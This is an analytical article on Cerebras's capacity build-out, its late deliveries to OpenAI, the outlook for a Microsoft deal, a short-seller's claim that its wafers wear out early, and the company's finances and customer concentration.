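Cerebras hasn't said how much capacity it was running in November, but this can be roughly estimated from its revenue. Core cloud revenue of $145 million a quarter is $580 million a year. At OpenAI's price of $27 million per megawatt, spread over three to five years, that would pay for about 65 to 105 megawatts. Other customers pay different prices, so the real number could lie outside this range. Growing from that range to 700 megawatts would mean a roughly seven- to elevenfold increase in a little over a year.

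| Expected date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 at the earliest | New data center space begins to open |
| Within months of the November call | Sites in Canada, France and Norway start up |
| January to March 2027 | Cerebras moves from the CS-3 to the CS-4; Microsoft revenue begins |
| Mid-2027 | Larger blocks of data center capacity begin to open |
| Early summer 2027 | CS-5 production begins |
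| July to December 2027 | Cerebras catches up on its deliveries to OpenAI |
| End of 2027 | All 700 megawatts delivered |

Reports of the call disagree about how much capacity will be in service by mid-2027. ServerNews reports that most of the 700 megawatts will be running by then, while Wallstreetcn quotes Komin as saying that the larger additions only start then. Wallstreetcn's version is more credible because it is based on a transcript and fits Cerebras's expectation that it won't catch up with OpenAI until the second half of the year. Little new hosted capacity is therefore likely to exist when Microsoft's payments begin.

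More than 75% of the new capacity will be outside the United States. Besides the sites in the table, Cerebras has signed for more space in Norway and Finland and was close to signing for its first South American site, in São Paulo. Foreign sites would help Microsoft in Europe, where customers often want their data processed within the region and where Microsoft has had to restrict new cloud subscriptions in some markets. An American programmer could also use a machine in Norway, with a delay of roughly a tenth of a second per request. But some government and corporate customers don't let their data leave the country, and a Norwegian site can't easily share requests with Microsoft's GPUs in Iowa.

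Changing machines adds some risk. Cerebras plans to increase output, introduce the CS-4 and begin making the CS-5 within about nine months, and a fault in a new design could delay the use of finished buildings. The CS-5 seems to be on schedule. Cerebras sent the design of its processor, the WSE-5, to TSMC on 15 June. By the November call, it had received working chips, was running models on them and had begun testing them inside a system. Feldman expects the CS-5 to perform twice as well as the CS-4.

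A site that opens late can therefore get better machines. If a site meant for CS-4s in January opens in August with CS-5s, the customer loses seven months but may get twice the output from each system. Whether Microsoft would benefit depends on whether it pays for megawatts, particular machines or tokens. Neither company has disclosed which.

### Late deliveries to OpenAI

Under its contract with OpenAI, Cerebras owes service credits, which reduce OpenAI's bill, when buildings are late. Cerebras reported in its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator (Form 10-Q) that it had fallen behind schedule and that credits began to accrue on 1 October 2026. The filing describes the credits before any adjustment for delays the contract excuses, so Cerebras may end up owing less.

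Cerebras delivers OpenAI's capacity in blocks. A block can be canceled if it is at least 90 days late, and Komin said on the call that either company can cancel it. He estimated that less than 5% of the committed megawatts could become cancelable in 2026. On a commitment of 750 megawatts, that is at most about 37 megawatts, worth around $1 billion over the life of the contract. ServerNews reports that neither company had canceled anything.

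The estimate is less reassuring than it sounds because it only runs to the end of the year. Ninety days from 1 October is 30 December, so if the credits began when the first late tranche fell due, capacity due later in the autumn wouldn't reach the 90-day limit until 2027, and the estimate would leave it out. Cerebras doesn't expect to be back on schedule until the second half of 2027, so more tranches could pass the limit before then.

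Komin expects the credits to have little effect on revenue or margins because they are small relative to the backlog, and Cerebras has already deducted them from it and will spread the cost over several years. He is probably right. OpenAI also has little reason to cancel, since it wants more fast capacity than Cerebras can supply and would lose its place in the queue. Feldman says OpenAI's other data centers are late too.

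### What OpenAI's claim leaves for Microsoft

Cerebras still owes OpenAI nearly all of the capacity it agreed to supply. OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue, or about $72 million. The cost of customer warrants reduced Cerebras's reported revenue by $36 million, and if all of that related to OpenAI, its total before the reduction would be $108 million. At the price for a four-year contract, $72 million to $108 million a quarter corresponds to about 43 to 65 megawatts. Cerebras has until the end of 2028 to supply the other 700 or so, which is as much as it has secured for all its customers through 2027.

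No published term gives OpenAI priority for every new building, but Cerebras has strong reasons to serve it first. Each month of delay adds to the credits Cerebras owes OpenAI, a long delay puts contracts at risk, and OpenAI is also a lender to Cerebras. If Cerebras gave Microsoft a site that OpenAI was waiting for, it would in effect pay a penalty.

Wheatley is more optimistic, concluding that customers other than OpenAI needn't wait so long because OpenAI accounts for so much of the backlog. That may be true for companies buying machines, but it is doubtful for customers of Cerebras's cloud, who need space in the same few data centers as OpenAI.

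Cerebras knew about the delays when it signed with Microsoft and still expects revenue by March. If it is hosting the service, the most likely explanation is that it will start small, perhaps with a few megawatts at a site that OpenAI doesn't need or can't use. To host a large service in the first quarter, Cerebras would need either space it hasn't announced or OpenAI's agreement to wait longer.

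Microsoft could gain if OpenAI canceled a tranche, because the building would still open eventually and Cerebras would need another customer for it. Thirty-seven megawatts would add little to Azure but would be useful for a premium coding service.

Microsoft may have negotiated its own credits for late capacity, but credits would not replace the capacity itself. If Microsoft had already sold a fast Copilot service, it would have to limit the number of users or run some requests more slowly on GPUs. It would be safer to launch only after the machines are running, as OpenAI did by admitting selected customers first.

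### If the machines go into Azure buildings

Installing the machines in Azure data centers would remove Cerebras's worst bottleneck, because Microsoft would supply the land, power and building shell. Amazon's agreement with Cerebras works this way. OpenAI's claim on the capacity Cerebras hosts would also matter much less. Supply would then be limited by how many machines Cerebras can make, and manufacturing is where it is expanding fastest.

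A tenfold increase in manufacturing would help considerably at this scale. Fifty megawatts of computing equipment is about 2,000 CS-3s or 385 CS-4 racks. Cerebras doesn't publish its monthly output, so it's unclear how many weeks of production that represents. OpenAI's new sites will also need machines but can't take them until the sites open. Until then, Cerebras can sell those machines to a customer with a building ready.

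The work would shift to Microsoft, which would have to provide colder water than its GPU racks need, train its technicians and check the machines against its security rules. If Microsoft takes as long as Amazon and Oracle, Cerebras could earn revenue from an Azure installation on delivery in the first quarter, but the installation wouldn't serve customers until spring or summer.

Installing the machines in Microsoft's data centers would also make the shortage of buildings Microsoft's problem instead of Cerebras's, because the machines would take up power that Azure could use for GPUs.

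### Culper's claim that the wafers wear out

A buyer also needs the machines to last. On 28 October 2026, Culper Research published a report alleging that Cerebras's wafers fail after about two years of use. The same day, it disclosed a short position in Cerebras, which profits if the share price falls (EconoTimes, *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems*, 2026). The shares fell 5.66% that day, so Culper stood to gain whether or not the claim is true.

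The argument is about the strain that repeated heating and cooling puts on the wafer's packaging, which Cerebras says its flexible connector solved. According to Culper, as reported in ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026), Cerebras keeps the wafers hot by running useless calculations on them when they have no real work. Culper says an idle CS-2 draws 70% of its peak power and an idle CS-3 draws 80%, and that this constant load wears the wafers out in 1.4 to 2.3 years.

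Culper supports this with accounts from users whose systems failed sooner than they expected. It also says the connector material, which Feldman has described as a Cerebras invention, is a 40-year-old product from Paricon Technologies. It cites a Cerebras employee as saying that an outside supplier provides the material.

A third piece of evidence comes from Cerebras's own accounts. According to Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation* (2026), Culper found that Cerebras had assumed a useful life of 1.5 to 3 years for its data center equipment in early draft filings but 3 to 5 years in the final ones. The law firm, which is looking for shareholders to represent in a possible lawsuit, repeats Culper's allegations without adding evidence.

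The origin of the connector bears on Feldman's credibility but not on how long a wafer lasts, since a bought material can work as well as an invented one. Running idle machines hot is plausible engineering, and it could reduce wear from repeated heating and cooling while increasing wear from constant current. The users' accounts are the most direct evidence, but they can't establish a typical life without showing how many systems failed and how many didn't. The revised accounting assumption deserves an explanation, since it could reflect better experience with newer machines or a wish for higher margins.

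Cerebras is not known to have answered the lifespan claim publicly. Levi & Korsinsky's *CBRS SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026), a notice from another law firm seeking clients, quotes Feldman as saying in June, before Culper's report, that the problems of thermal expansion, power and cooling were "solved years ago." On the November call, two weeks after the report, he said that Cerebras's yields were very high, but yield is the share of wafers that work when new and doesn't show how they age.

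According to the same notice, a June 2024 filing listed warranties of one to two years, and Cerebras's warranty provisions rose from about $538,000 in 2022 to $3.6 million in 2023. Revenue roughly tripled over that period, so provisions per dollar of sales about doubled. This is at most a small warning sign, because the figures predate the CS-3.

A short machine life would change the economics of hosting. OpenAI might pay $6.7 million a year for each megawatt, and rent would take $2.75 million of that at the rate in the Alabama lease. If the machines in a megawatt cost Cerebras $10 million to make, half of SemiAnalysis's minimum estimate of what a megawatt of CS-3s costs, they would have to run for about two and a half years to recover that cost, ignoring other costs.

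| Life of the machines | Machine cost per year | Rent per year | Left from $6.7 million, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $2.5 million | $2.75 million | $1.45 million |
| 2 years | $5 million | $2.75 million | A loss of $1.05 million |

Who bears the risk of failed machines depends on the contract. If Cerebras hosts the service, it has to replace them, and Microsoft's main worry is whether Cerebras can afford to. If Microsoft buys the machines, it bears the loss when a wafer fails after a two-year warranty, unless it negotiated better terms. If Microsoft leases them, most of the risk would stay with Cerebras.

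Much of the dispute should resolve with time. The CS-3 launched in March 2024, so if the machines lasted only two years, many of the earliest would already have failed, and the cost should start to appear in warranty provisions and cloud margins. A good record for the CS-3 wouldn't prove much about the CS-4, which puts nearly twice the power through each wafer. Culper's claim is unproven, but a careful customer would ask for failure records and a longer warranty before buying these machines.

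### Money and customers

Cerebras can pay for its next stage of building but not for everything it hopes to build. MarketBeat (2026) reports that it had $3.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, before its listing raised another $6.4 billion. Converge Digest's *Cerebras Posts Q1 Revenue, Expands OpenAI and AWS Partnerships* (2026) also lists an $850 million credit line. The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* puts Cerebras's cash at the end of June at $6.74 million, but the figure must be in billions, given the size of the share sale a few weeks earlier.

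At $10 million per megawatt, machines for another 500 megawatts would cost $5 billion. Rent on 700 megawatts at the Alabama price would be $1.9 billion a year, although customers repay some data center costs and not all of the space will be open before 2028. Cerebras could pay for this with its cash and revenue if the buildings open and the customers arrive roughly on time. Komin says the company is also negotiating for capacity measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt of machines would cost $10 billion at the same price per megawatt, which helps explain why Feldman is looking at further financing.

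Cerebras's operations don't yet fund its growth. 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) gives a third-quarter gross margin of 20%, against the 35.7% analysts expected, and operating expenses of $266.2 million. On revenue of $210.8 million, that is an operating loss of about $224 million. 24/7 Wall St. attributes much of the quarter's loss to two non-cash items, $155.1 million in stock-based pay and $36.4 million for customer warrants. Without them, the operating loss is about $32 million. Cerebras also reported an adjusted net profit of $30 million, its first as a public company. That profit evidently didn't come from operations, and its most likely source is interest on the money raised in the listing.

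Three customers provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, according to the 10-Q:

| Customer | Share of revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | 38% | $80 million |
| OpenAI | 34% | $72 million |
| G42 | 7% | $15 million |
| All others | 21% | $44 million |

The two Abu Dhabi customers' share of revenue has fallen from 86% in 2025 to 45%, but future revenue depends mostly on OpenAI. According to Wallstreetcn, managers said in August that the backlog, then $25.4 billion, included nothing from Amazon or any other hyperscaler, so Amazon's June agreement seems to have added no firm commitment. Cerebras expects OpenAI's share of revenue to fall over time, but that seems unlikely in 2027, when OpenAI is due to receive much of the new capacity.

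Microsoft's risk therefore depends on how OpenAI does. If OpenAI pays and expands, Microsoft has to compete with it for capacity. A sharp cutback by OpenAI would leave plenty of capacity for Microsoft, but Cerebras might then struggle to pay its rent, since its Alabama lease alone runs for ten years. The cash from Cerebras's listing makes a sudden failure unlikely in 2027. For a longer contract, Microsoft would want the right to take over the machines or the lease if Cerebras could no longer run the service.
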